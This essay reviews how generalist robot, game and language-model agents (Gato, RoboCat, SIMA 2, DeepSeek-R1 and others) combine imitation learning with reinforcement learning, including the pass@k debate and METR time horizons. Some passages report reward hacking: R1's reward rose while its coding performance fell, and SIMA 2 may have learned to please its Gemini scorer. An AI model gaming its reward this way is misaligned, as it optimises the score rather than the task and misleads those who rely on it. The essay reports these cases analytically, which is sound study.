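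Bousmalis and colleagues also used the model to generate more training data. They fine-tuned a copy on 100 to 1,000 human demonstrations of a new task, let the copy attempt the task on real robots, added its episodes to the dataset and trained a new generalist on everything. In a small test on four tasks, a network trained with these extra episodes did better on every task than one trained with only the human demonstrations. They acknowledge that the loop is partly RL, since later versions learn from what earlier ones did. But each version trains by prediction on a fixed dataset, and people decide when to collect more.

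Gato's hardest stacking task was placing a blue block on a green one, where it succeeded 60% of the time after 500 human demonstrations. A version of RoboCat trained on a reduced set of tasks reached 88% with the same demonstrations. The comparison is not quite even, because Gato also had simulated episodes of the task, while RoboCat had already trained on those block shapes.

The reduced version had learned only from RL agents, which makes one further test unusually interesting. Bousmalis and colleagues fine-tuned it on the blue-on-green task with recordings from two different sources:

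| Source of the new recordings | 100 episodes | 500 episodes |
|---|---|---|
| An expert agent | 63% | 84% |
| People | 82% | 88% |

The Gato paper had no experiment like this, in which only the demonstrator changes. Here the network learned better from people than from the agent, especially when recordings were scarce, even though people moved less smoothly and paused often. But the experiment covered only one task, and in both cases the network had already learned from RL agents. So human recordings can replace an agent's when a network learns something new, but this experiment doesn't show whether human recordings would have been enough from the start.

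RoboCat also benefited more from breadth than Gato did. The full version outperformed the reduced version even on the tasks the reduced version was trained on, whereas training on unrelated domains had seemed to hurt Gato's stacking. RoboCat trained on a family of related robot tasks, which is close to the middle course nostalgebraist had favoured.

RoboCat also transferred to a robot it had never controlled, which had a three-fingered hand and twice as many controls as the arms in its training data. The reduced version scored zero on this robot before fine-tuning. The full version lifted a gear 56% of the time after fine-tuning on 500 demonstrations and 86% after 1,000. Large vision models fine-tuned on the same demonstrations did very badly, so RoboCat evidently learned something from its robot training data that the vision models had not learned from pictures alone.

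RoboCat only slightly outperformed Gato on the standard stacking benchmark, averaging 80% to Gato's 78%, and on one set of shapes it did much worse, at 68% to Gato's 96%. With physical robots, it built towers in 23% of attempts and inverted pyramids in 17%. Human operators built the pyramids only 52% of the time, so RoboCat's low success rate on them was partly due to the task being hard even for the demonstrators.

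### Robots that start with the web

RoboCat's transformer, like Gato's, began with random weights. A month later, another Google DeepMind team started with pretrained image-and-text models of up to 55 billion parameters (Brohan et al., 2023, *RT-2*). The team trained them further on recordings of people operating robots in office kitchens, while continuing to use web data and without using any reward. They wrote each robot command as a short string of whole numbers, so the models could produce commands the same way they produced captions.

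RT-2 succeeded 62% of the time on objects, backgrounds and surroundings that were absent from the robot recordings, compared with 32% for its predecessor RT-1, which had no such pretraining. It could move a drink can to a photograph of Taylor Swift, though no demonstration had involved her. But Brohan and colleagues found that it learned no new movements from the web. The pretraining helped it work out which object an instruction meant, but its arm was still limited to the skills in the human demonstrations.

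However, a robot can learn movements from recordings of other robots. The Open X-Embodiment collaboration (2023) pooled more than a million episodes from 22 kinds of robot. A fairly small network trained on the pool beat the contributing laboratories' own methods by about 50% on average when the laboratories had little data. When a laboratory had plenty of data, the small network did no better than one trained on that robot alone, but a 55-billion-parameter model did better. The larger model also succeeded about three times as often as RT-2 at skills that appeared only in another robot's recordings.

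For robot arms, then, broad training apparently goes from hurting performance to helping it as networks grow, and does so at a practical network size. Robot arms have a lot in common with one another, though, so the finding does not necessarily apply to Gato's mixture of robot arms and Atari games.

Google DeepMind's later models extended the transfer to robots with less similar bodies. Google DeepMind (2025) reported that Gemini Robotics 1.5 could carry movements from one robot to another without being specialised for each. A humanoid running the model could do tasks that the training data showed only on ALOHA 2, a table-top robot with two arms.

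The start-up Physical Intelligence trained π0 (2024) and its successor π0.5 by imitation alone, and added reward later. π0, its first model, began with a small image-and-text model and imitated about 10,000 hours of human demonstrations on seven robot set-ups. π0.5 was meant to work in homes that were not in its training data. According to Physical Intelligence, the main idea was to train on very mixed data, including recordings from simpler robots with one arm or no wheels. Only a few per cent of the examples in the first training phase showed a mobile robot doing housework.

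In November 2025 Physical Intelligence published π*0.6, which also learned from its own practice. The robots attempted tasks such as making espresso, and people took over to correct their mistakes, much as in DAgger. A second network learned to estimate how close each situation was to success. The training program then labelled each action according to whether the outcome was better or worse than that estimate. The policy learned to predict actions given their labels, and when the policy controlled the robot, the program always supplied the "better" label.

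Physical Intelligence calls this reinforcement learning, and reward did shape the result, but the policy's loss is still a form of imitation. The method descends from Decision Transformer, with a judgement on each action in place of a target score for the whole episode. On the hardest tasks, the practice more than doubled the number of jobs the robot finished per hour and roughly halved its failures, and these improvements determine whether anybody can use the robot.

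Gemini Robotics 2, released in July 2026, can control a whole humanoid body to walk, crouch and reach. Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*, writes that a smaller version adapts to new two-armed robots within a few hours, typically from fewer than 200 examples. RoboCat needed 500 to 1,000 examples for its new arm, though the tasks were different.

DeepMind followed it with Parada's *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) in November. *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that success rates across more than 200 tasks improved by 30% to 100% over the earlier baseline, depending on the type of task. Some individual changes are larger than that range suggests. 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026) lists an increase from 0% to 93% for closing the lid of a toolbox and from 0% to 52% for sweeping rubbish into a dustpan.

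In a trial on working Mercedes-Benz production lines, a humanoid sorted metal brackets into containers with 96% success. A separate reasoning model tracked the job's progress while 2.5 moved the arms and hands. 凤凰网 notes that DeepMind did not disclose the number of attempts. If the figure is per bracket, a run of ten would be sorted without error only about two-thirds of the time.

These results are evidence only that pretrained models can control many robots well. They don't help much in deciding whether reinforcement learning is needed, because Parada does not explain who demonstrated the tasks for Gemini Robotics 2 or whether RL played a part, and Google DeepMind's product page, *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, has no training details either.

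### Learning from one demonstration

Showing Gato a demonstration of a new task did not help it much, but four years later a robotics company reported that the same approach worked.

The company Generalist starts its models differently from most of the field. It trained GEN-1, released in April 2026, from scratch instead of building on an image-and-text model. Pretraining used more than half a million hours of recordings from people who wore cheap sensing devices during ordinary activities, and no robot data. For each new job, Generalist then adapted the model with about an hour of data from the robot, and added RL and other refinements.

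On three tasks (servicing robot vacuums, folding boxes and packing phones), GEN-1 succeeded 99% of the time. Its predecessor GEN-0 averaged 64%, and a network without pretraining averaged 19%. The gain from 19% to 64% is good evidence for pretraining on human activity. GEN-1's further gain is harder to interpret, because it had more data, more computation and better algorithms as well as RL. Generalist credits some of GEN-1's speed to learning from experience. GEN-1 folds a box in about 12 seconds, roughly a third of the time that GEN-0 and π0 took, and can work faster than the people who demonstrated the task.

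In August, Generalist's *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners* reported that a robot could do a task after a single demonstration, with no change to the model's weights. The demonstration is a recording of 3 to 12 seconds, made by a person holding a pair of grippers or by the robot itself, which the user puts into the model's input. The robot succeeded 59% of the time across ten short tasks, such as opening a zip or twisting the lid off a jar, and 83% of the time after ten training steps on five minutes of recordings per task.

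The contrast with Gato is surprising at first, because Reed and colleagues trained Gato to use prompts, whereas Generalist did not train GEN-1.5 to do so. GEN-1.5's training sequences never jumped from one recording to another, as a prompted sequence does. But its context window holds 30 seconds, about ninety times as much as Gato's on the stacking task, so a whole demonstration fits with room to spare.

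A longer window can't be the full explanation, since the training data must also make the earlier context useful for prediction. Generalist suggests that physical work is naturally repetitive. In a recording of somebody packing boxes, the way they packed the previous box is an excellent guide to how they will pack the next one, and a network that learns to use this repetition will also use a demonstration. Gato's window was too short to contain even one complete grasp, let alone two similar ones.

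It is less clear how much the robot learns from the demonstration. Generalist gives no success rate for the ten tasks without a prompt, and a two-handed robot might try to twist open a closed jar without being shown how. The tasks may also resemble things in the pretraining data. The company describes brief adaptation as closer to reminding the model of something it nearly knows. If so, the prompt selects a skill that came from half a million hours of people's work.

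Some of the behaviour is harder to explain as selection. When given separate recordings of unzipping a pouch and taking money out of it, GEN-1.5 did both in sequence and added connecting movements that were in neither recording. Recordings made in a simulator also worked as prompts for the real robot, although GEN-1.5's pretraining included no simulation.

Covering an object that a robot needs would test whether it plans or only imitates, and one example comes close to this test. Generalist fine-tuned the model for a single step on recordings of a person putting a block into a bowl. When a sheet of paper covered the bowl, the robot sometimes removed the paper first. The task recordings contained no paper, and the company knows of no such task in the pretraining data.

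After taking the paper off the bowl, the robot sometimes put it back, as a tidy person would, though this did nothing for its assigned goal. The model was trained on nearly two million scenes of human activity, which surely included people uncovering things and covering them again. Imitation of habits explains both actions, including the removal of the paper, which on its own looks like planning. Under either explanation, the critics of 2022 who thought an imitator would be helpless when faced with an unexpected obstacle were too pessimistic about imitators with this much data.

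### Games learned from people

The data problem is clearest in video games. People have uploaded enormous amounts of gameplay video, but without the button presses that an imitation-trained model has to copy.

OpenAI published *Video PreTraining* (VPT) within weeks of Gato's release. Baker and colleagues (2022) paid people to play Minecraft for about 2,000 hours and recorded their keyboard and mouse input. They trained a network to infer the player's action from the frames before and after it, which is much easier than predicting the action in advance. They then used that network to label 70,000 hours of online video and trained a second network on the labelled video by behaviour cloning.

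The clone could chop trees and craft basic items, and after further imitation training on recordings of the early game, it made stone tools. Baker and colleagues then applied RL, with rewards for items on the way to a diamond pickaxe, a tool that takes a skilled player more than twenty minutes to make. The agent made one in 2.5% of its ten-minute episodes. It needed both kinds of training, since imitation alone never produced the pickaxe and the same RL applied to a network with random weights earned almost no reward.

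The closest copy of Gato is JAT, an open model that Gallouédec and colleagues released along with their data. Like Gato, it started from random weights and learned mainly by imitating RL agents, on 157 control tasks. It beat human players at 21 Atari games, about as many as Gato. JAT confirms that Gato's method works outside DeepMind, but it was tested mostly on tasks it had trained on, so it adds little evidence about transfer to new tasks.

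Google DeepMind (2024) switched to human demonstrators for SIMA, an agent that follows instructions in three-dimensional games. It sees the screen and operates a keyboard and mouse. Trained on all the games together, it did 67% better on average than agents trained on one game each. An agent trained on all but one game did nearly as well on the missing game as an agent trained only on that game. On Atari, by contrast, the specialist easily beat Gato. SIMA's games have the same controls and similar physics, whereas Atari games such as Pong and Breakout differ even in camera angle.

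Some of SIMA's recordings also address the self-delusion problem that Ortega and colleagues described, in which an imitator cannot see what its demonstrator knew. In these recordings, one person watched the screen and gave instructions while another played. Each instruction came before the action and caused it, so the network received the information the player was acting on. The descriptions that players gave of their own recordings afterwards had no such causal link to what they had been trying to do.

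ByteDance's *Lumine* (late 2025) shows how much imitation alone can do in games. It started from an image-and-text model and was trained to imitate about 1,700 hours of people playing Genshin Impact. It completed the game's five-hour opening story, which is a very long time for an agent trained by imitation to play without getting stuck. Without further training, it also finished the first chapter of Honkai: Star Rail, which is about as long, and a hundred minutes of missions in Wuthering Waves. The three games are closely related, and the same studio makes two of them, so this is an easier test of transfer than unrelated games would be.

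NitroGen, from Nvidia and several universities, was trained on 40,000 hours of video from more than 1,000 games. Its builders looked for videos where the player shows a picture of the controller on screen, and read the button presses from that picture rather than guessing them. After fine-tuning on a game it had not seen, NitroGen succeeded up to 52% more often, in relative terms, than a network trained from scratch on the same recordings. It uses no reward and takes no language instructions.

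### SIMA 2 and the limits of a pretrained model

In *SIMA 2*, DeepMind's SIMA Team (2025) started with Gemini Flash-Lite, a small version of Google's language-and-image model, and trained it to imitate recordings that came mostly from people. A larger Gemini model wrote reasoning and dialogue to go with some of the recordings. The team then trained the agent with RL on tasks where a program could check whether it had succeeded.

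Before any of this training, Gemini Flash-Lite succeeded at 3.2% of the game tasks and the larger Gemini Pro at 7.0%, despite the researchers' considerable work on the prompts. SIMA Team conclude that competent action of this kind is "not an emergent property of current large-scale pretraining" on language and images. This is about as direct a test as anyone has made of the claim that agents emerge from pretraining alone, and the claim did not hold for 2025's models. The result agrees with that of the Gato version pretrained only on text and pictures. The claim has much more support if "pretraining" includes recordings of people acting, as it did for GEN-1.5.

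The finished SIMA 2 agent roughly doubled SIMA 1's success rate and came close to human players on the games it had trained on. In two games it had never seen, Minecraft and the Viking game ASKA, it beat SIMA 1 by more than ten percentage points. It completed tasks in 26 of 50 Minecraft categories, compared with two for SIMA 1. People new to these games also found them hard. On a sample of the tasks, they succeeded about 19% of the time in Minecraft and 32% in ASKA. SIMA 2 differs from SIMA 1 in its starting model, its data and its use of RL, so these figures don't show which difference contributed most to the improvement.

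Training on games weakened some of Gemini's other abilities. After imitation, it scored about a quarter lower on a mathematics test and about a sixth lower on a science test. RL then recovered part of the loss in mathematics but slightly lowered performance in science and coding. Interference persisted even though the researchers mixed ordinary Gemini training data in with the game data to prevent it.

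The SIMA Team then had SIMA 2 improve by itself in ASKA. One Gemini model proposed tasks, SIMA 2 attempted them, and another Gemini model scored video of each attempt from 0 to 100. The agent then trained on its own scored attempts. On a fixed set of tasks, it passed fewer than a quarter at first and all of them by the end, when its average score was higher than that of experienced human players.

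Gemini both provides the reward and judges the results in this experiment, so some of the gain could come from the agent learning to do what Gemini scores highly. When a person gave it instructions, the improved agent got much further through ASKA's sequence of technologies than the original, and built a shelter within an hour. This is a partial check, because whether a shelter has been built doesn't depend on Gemini's judgment.

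The team repeated the process in worlds generated by Genie 3, a model that turns a description into a scene that can be explored. After practising in cities, SIMA 2 did better on most of its test tasks in natural landscapes. RL thus helped outside the domain where the agent practised, which it had barely done in Szot and colleagues' experiments. However, the city and nature tasks were fairly similar, since both mainly involved finding the way to something, such as a lollipop in a shop or a mushroom in a wood.

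### How the recipe changed

| System | Main demonstrators | Built on an image-and-text model | RL stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gato (2022) | RL agents | no | no |
| VPT (2022) | people | no | yes |
| RoboCat (2023) | RL agents and people | no | no |
| RT-2 (2023) | people | yes | no |
| JAT (2024) | RL agents | no | no |
| SIMA (2024) | people | no | no |
| π0 (2024) | people | yes | no |
| π*0.6 (2025) | people, then its own practice | yes | yes |
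| Lumine (2025) | people | yes | no |
| NitroGen (2025) | people | no | no |
| SIMA 2 (2025) | people | yes | yes |
| GEN-1 (2026) | people | no | yes |

The clearest change is in the first column. Apart from JAT and part of RoboCat, the later systems did not need demonstrations from a reward-trained agent. They show, as Gato could not, that a network can become competent at a wide range of physical tasks and games without copying anything that RL produced. However, all of these systems act in ways that people can demonstrate, using arms, hands, keyboards and controllers. None of them controls walking bodies with missing limbs, as Gato did.

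The move to pretrained image-and-text models is less uniform. Starting from such a model clearly helped RT-2 with unfamiliar objects, and it gave SIMA 2 knowledge of Minecraft that the system could not have learned by playing other games. But GEN-1 and NitroGen did well without one. Both had very large collections of recorded actions, and developers without such data probably gain more from pretraining on the web.

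Four of the twelve systems used reward, always after imitation. Training with reward let VPT obtain an item that it never reached through imitation, and it made Physical Intelligence's robots faster and more reliable. Developers can now also apply RL to tasks that have no game score and for which no one has written a reward function. People's judgements trained RoboCat's success detectors, and Gemini's scores served as the reward in ASKA. All four systems got their breadth from imitation and used reward afterwards, which is close to the order that Brown and colleagues proposed for language models in 2020.

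Few developers have copied Gato's most unusual choice, which was to train the same model on Atari games and robot arm control. Most now combine data from different robots or from different games, where transfer has been good, and rely on a model pretrained on web data for the rest.

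## What the training of language models has shown since

SIMA 2 and most vision-language-action models were built from networks pretrained largely on text, and the broadest agents of 2026 are language models. These agents write and run software, search the web and operate other programs, so they are a harder test of both claims drawn from Gato than Gato was. Their training combines imitation and reward, usually in that order.

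### Imitation first, then checked answers

Training starts with pretraining, in which the model predicts the next token in trillions of tokens of text, most of which people wrote. Predicting a document token by token amounts to cloning the behaviour of whoever wrote it, so this stage is imitation learning on far more data than any collection of robot recordings contains. In *supervised fine-tuning*, the model then imitates a much smaller set of good answers. Next, it attempts tasks whose outcomes a program can check, such as maths problems with known answers or code that must pass tests, and RL makes the successful attempts more likely. Many developers add another round of RL in which a second network, trained on people's preferences between answers, supplies the reward.

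RL on checked answers became prominent in September 2024 with OpenAI's o1, the first of the *reasoning models*, which write out a long *chain of thought* before answering. OpenAI published little about how it trained o1. Four months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a comparable model, and Guo, Yang and colleagues' *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) described its training in unusual detail.

### Reward without worked examples

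Guo and colleagues started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, which has 671 billion parameters and had trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. To make a model called R1-Zero, they skipped supervised fine-tuning and went straight to RL. For each question, the model wrote 16 answers. An answer earned reward for a correct result and for keeping to a required format, but nothing for the reasoning itself, so the model could reason in any way that worked. The algorithm then scored each answer against the others in its group:

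A = (r − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Suppose 4 of the 16 answers are correct and all 16 have the right format. If a correct answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so correct answers score +1.73 and wrong ones −0.58. Training then makes the correct answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely. If all 16 answers are wrong, none differs from the mean, so the model learns nothing from the question.

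R1-Zero wrote about 5.3 million answers over 10,400 training steps. Its score on the 2024 AIME, an American school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, well above the average human competitor. Its answers grew much longer, and words such as "wait", "mistake" and "check" became five to seven times as common, because the model was learning to go back over its work and try another approach. It developed this habit, which models trained by imitation often lack, through rewards based on its final answers.

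R1-Zero used no supervised examples, but it still relied on imitation in pretraining. Its pretraining data contained a great deal of mathematics and code, along with web pages containing many answers generated by OpenAI's models. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that the base model had been trained on many worked solutions, so it could produce plausible attempts for RL to select from. They also applied RL to Qwen2-Math-7B, a small model that predates o1 and so could not have been trained on a reasoning model's output. It reached 22.3% on the AIME, compared with 7.9% for the version fine-tuned to follow instructions. Reasoning-model output in the pretraining data therefore does not fully explain the gains from RL, though this improvement was much smaller than R1-Zero's.

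RL also failed when the base model was too weak. In early experiments with models of 7 and 16 billion parameters, the answers grew longer and more repetitive without becoming noticeably more accurate. Szot and colleagues found something similar with their embodied agent, as RL without prior imitation never caught up.

R1-Zero solved problems with checkable answers well but was a poor general assistant. It mixed English and Chinese in the same chain of thought and often ignored instructions. To make R1, the version meant for users, Guo and colleagues alternated imitation with RL. The table shows the score at each stage. IF-Eval measures how often a model follows instructions exactly.

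| Model | Training after pretraining | AIME 2024 | IF-Eval |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | RL only | 77.9 | 46.6 |
| R1, stage 1 | imitation of a few thousand examples | 59.0 | 71.7 |
| R1, stage 2 | RL on reasoning problems | 74.0 | 72.0 |
| R1, stage 3 | imitation of about 800,000 selected samples | 78.1 | 78.1 |
| R1, final | RL on reasoning and on preferences | 79.8 | 83.3 |

A few thousand examples took the model most of the way from 15.6% to R1-Zero's score, so imitation can bring out reasoning too, given good enough demonstrations. Stage 3 is the closest to Gato's training. The stage 2 model generated many candidate answers, DeepSeek kept the best, and a model learned to imitate them alongside other material. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey, describes this step as continuing from the stage 2 model, but the settings Guo and colleagues give show it starting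 again from DeepSeek-V3-Base. If it did start from the base model, a network not itself trained with RL did slightly better on the AIME than the RL-trained network it mostly copied, probably because DeepSeek had filtered out the bad answers, as Reed and colleagues filtered Gato's episodes.

Guo and colleagues were much more cautious with the preference reward, which they used only for the last 400 of 1,700 steps in the final stage. When they used it for longer, the model's reward kept rising while its performance on programming problems fell, an example of reward hacking. They relied on imitation for tasks such as creative writing, where a program cannot check whether an answer is good.

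### Copying R1 against practising alone

DeepSeek then ran a comparison that the Gato project had lacked, using two copies of the same base model, Qwen2.5-32B. It trained one with RL on mathematics, code and science problems for more than 10,000 steps, and trained the other only to imitate the 800,000 samples made with R1.

| Training of the 32-billion-parameter model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond (science) | LiveCodeBench |
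|---|---|---|---|---|
| RL on its own attempts | 47.0 | 91.6 | 55.0 | 40.2 |
| Imitation of R1 | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 | 57.2 |

Imitation did better than reinforcement learning (RL) on every test. It also worked on models far too small for DeepSeek's RL to have helped much. A model with 1.5 billion parameters, about Gato's size, scored 28.9% on the AIME math exam after imitating R1, while OpenAI's much larger GPT-4o scored 9.3%.

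This repeats Gato's pattern, in which reward produces a skilled demonstrator and imitation then spreads the skill with less compute. The 32-billion-parameter imitator was trained without reward and beat a rival trained on reward, but its demonstrations existed only because DeepSeek had run RL on a model twenty times its size. Anyone who saw only the imitator could conclude, as some readers did from Gato, that RL had been unnecessary. Guo and colleagues call distillation economical and effective, but expect that going beyond human intelligence may still take stronger base models and more RL.

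Even pretraining is now more influenced by RL than it was for GPT-3. A model that learns from today's web imitates both people and the chatbots whose answers people have posted there, and developers trained many of those chatbots with RL. Anyone could look up which algorithm had produced each recording in Gato's training data, but nobody can do this for a web page, so it is getting harder to build a large language model that has never imitated a demonstrator trained with RL.

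### Whether RL adds abilities or only reliability

R1-Zero's rise from 15.6% to 77.9% has two possible explanations. RL may have taught the model to solve problems that were beyond it, or it may have made the model solve reliably what it could already solve now and then. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tried to separate them with a measure called *pass@k*. The model attempts each problem k times, and the problem counts as solved if any attempt is right. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, then

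pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Suppose a test has two problems. The base model solves the first 20% of the time and the second 2% of the time, while the RL-trained model solves the first 90% of the time and never solves the second. With one attempt per problem, the RL-trained model averages 45% and the base model 11%. With 128 attempts per problem, the RL-trained model reaches only 50%, because it never solves the second problem, while the base model reaches about 96%.

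Yue and colleagues compared base models of 7 to 32 billion parameters with RL-trained versions on mathematics, and ran similar tests on code and on problems with images. They repeatedly found that the RL-trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models caught up and passed them when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of mathematics problems, the largest base model solved about 9% more of the problems than its RL-trained version at 128 attempts. The base models also already gave reasonable probability to the RL-trained models' solutions.

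A model given hundreds of attempts may sometimes guess a number correctly, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems. On one set of school mathematics problems, the base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of the 25 hard problems it got right, and the RL-trained model had one for 23 of 25. Guessing is even less of a concern with code, which has to pass a set of tests.

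The result fits what Miłosz and colleagues saw in chess, where RL mostly promoted moves that the imitator already ranked highly. The scoring rule suggests a reason. A base model that solves a problem once in a thousand attempts has a 64% chance of solving it within 1,024 tries. But during RL, a group of 16 attempts has only a 1.6% chance of including a success each time the problem comes up. RL therefore rarely reinforces that solution, and training on easier problems may make it even less likely.

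Yue and colleagues also found that distillation, unlike RL, widened the range of problems a model could solve. The teacher is usually a bigger model with richer pretraining, so a small student may be gaining access to what the teacher learned by predicting text. This may be true even when the teacher is R1, which was trained with RL, because RL may only have made that knowledge easier to sample.

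If RL only sharpens abilities a model already has, the first claim drawn from Gato looks stronger than the success of reasoning models would suggest, because the abilities would come from imitation and reward would only make them reliable. There are two good reasons not to draw that conclusion.

On long tasks, a model's ability to finish depends on how reliably it performs each step. If a job takes 50 steps and a model gets each one right 90% of the time, it finishes the job in about 0.5% of attempts. At 99% per step, it finishes 60% of the time. At 60% per step, it would succeed about once in 120 billion attempts, so no practical number of attempts would reveal a "latent" ability to do the job. An agent working on a real system also can't usually try 128 times and keep the best result, because somebody would have to recognise that result and undo the other 127. The success rate on a single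 attempt (pass@1) is therefore often the measure that matters for agents.

The other reason is that the finding may depend on how researchers have run RL so far. One of the coding models that Yue and colleagues tested had trained for only 832 steps, compared with 10,400 for R1-Zero, and they themselves called for longer training, better exploration and more interaction with an environment. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) used synthetic problems to make it clear exactly what pretraining had covered. It found that RL did raise success within 128 attempts, but only if pretraining had left room for improvement and the RL problems were hard for the model but not out of reach.

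The title of a June 2026 paper, *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, is a near-verbatim reply to Yue and colleagues. A *curriculum* presents problems in an order suited to what the model can do at each point. This might help because RL needs successes to reinforce. If practice on simpler versions of a hard problem raises the success rate from one in a thousand to one in twenty, the chance that a group of 16 attempts includes a success rises from 1.6% to 56%. DeepMind's XLand agents had also needed a curriculum.

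The evidence suggests that many RL runs up to 2025 mostly made existing abilities reliable, at least in models of modest size. It doesn't show that RL can do no more than that. AlphaZero is a counterexample for systems with a perfect simulator that takes little compute to run, because it began with no human games to learn from.

### When the human data runs out

David Silver and Richard Sutton, who had both worked on "Reward is enough", argued for a larger role for reward in their 2025 essay "Welcome to the Era of Experience". They say that in mathematics, coding and science, developers have used up most of the human data that could improve a strong model, or soon will. More fundamentally, human data cannot contain theorems and inventions that nobody has thought of yet. Amii's *The Era of Experience & The Age of Design* (2025), which introduces a talk by Sutton, describes the proposed change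 as a move beyond learning only from human data, to systems that learn from their own interactions and observations.

The argument is strongest where an attempt is quick and its result is easy to check. A model can attempt a million proofs overnight and have a program verify each one, but a new drug takes years to test. Silver and Sutton suggest taking rewards from measurements in the world, such as heart rate and sleep for a system that gives fitness advice. That would provide rewards for more tasks, though a system that maximises a measurement may improve the number without improving anyone's health.

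Their argument also depends on how the pass@k dispute is resolved. If RL could only bring out what pretraining had put in, the supply of human data would limit both stages, and practice would reach the same limit a little later. But if a good curriculum lets a model build on its own successes, each round of practice creates material that no person wrote, which raises the limit.

Imitation would still be useful if human data ran out. R1's third stage imitated answers that an earlier model had found by RL, and AlphaZero's network copied its own search. Developers can keep using imitation to combine and spread skills after people stop being the best source of them.

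### What the agents of 2026 can do

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI agents, publishes a closely watched measure called the *time horizon*. This is the length of task, measured by how long skilled people take, that a model completes half the time. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, horizons doubled every four months on METR's original plot. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues updated the plot with tasks that take people far longer and found that some capabilities are still improving exponentially.

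The exact horizons are less certain than the trend. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error as large as the differences between individual testers would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A measured horizon of 10 hours, for example, could then be anywhere from about 4 to 23 hours.

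Even 4 hours would be far longer than the 20 seconds of a Gato stacking episode. The LessWrong commenter who called Gato a mimic had expected a shortage of long recordings to hold imitators back. Language models got around much of that shortage. Pretraining gave them the knowledge that people had written down, though not the keystrokes that produced it, and RL let them practise using that knowledge on tasks where success could be checked at the end.

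Progress has been uneven in a way that suggests reward drives it. According to Newsroom America, the models do worse on tasks that need judgement than on coding. When METR asked them to design new tests of AI systems, its staff considered none of the tests useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. They are improving at this kind of work too, and newer models such as Opus 5.5 are "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, while models from a year earlier were "clearly below" it. OpenAI also found that its models did less well on real tasks set by its employees than on the more easily checked tasks in METR's original suite.

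This is roughly what one would expect if RL were responsible for much of the recent progress, because RL is easiest to apply where a program can check the answer. The timing also fits. Epoch AI found that several measures of AI capability began rising faster around when reasoning models appeared in 2024, but cautioned that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks that are harder to check.

But the pattern has other possible causes. The web has enormous amounts of code, often with discussion of what was wrong with earlier versions, and very little about how to design a good evaluation, so imitation alone would also favour coding. More RL has also not always brought a sudden jump. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had thought that greatly expanding RL might produce very fast progress in 2025. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) wrote that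 by August horizons were doubling about every 135 days, compared with about 210 historically. This speedup was much smaller than some had argued it would be.

### Dividing the credit

Developers do not disclose enough for outsiders to tell how much of these agents' ability comes from pretraining and how much from RL. For the leading models of 2026, they do not publish how much computing power each stage used, which tasks they used for RL, or how each model performed before RL.

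Outside evaluators with special access can't fill the gap. METR assessed how far AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, which had the right to remove confidential material from the published report. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to protect information "that could accelerate other AI developers". The assessment was not about pretraining and RL as such, but the training details that would settle the question are also the kind a competitor could use.

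R1 is the best-documented exception. RL for R1-Zero took about 101,000 GPU-hours on Nvidia's H800 chips, while DeepSeek had earlier put the pretraining of its base model at about 2.7 million. RL used less than 4% of the computation and raised the AIME score fivefold. Developers have since greatly expanded RL, so the proportion is probably different for 2026 models.

Even full disclosure would not allow credit to be divided neatly between the two stages, because the effect of each depends on the other. The same kind of RL that greatly improved DeepSeek-V3-Base did almost nothing for DeepSeek's smallest models, and DeepSeek-V3-Base without RL solved fewer than one AIME problem in six. A more useful experiment would start with three copies of one pretrained model and use the same amount of additional computing power to train one on more text, one on more demonstrations and one with RL, then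 compare them on long tasks that none of the three kinds of training had covered.
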